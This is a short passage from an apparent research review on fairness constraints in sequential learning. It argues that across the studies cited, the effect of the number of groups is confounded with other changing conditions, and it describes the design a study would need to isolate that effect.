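The number of groups, G, varies only together with other conditions. In the warfarin study, fairness removed more of the gain with two age groups than with three races, but the learner also saw only one of these two attributes. Grazzi and colleagues increased the number of groups from two to six, but also increased the number of candidates per round from two to ten. Freund and colleagues compared groupings by age, education and origin, partly in different countries. To isolate the effect of G, a study would have to divide the same people into more and more groups while keeping the arms,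 features and fairness rule the same.
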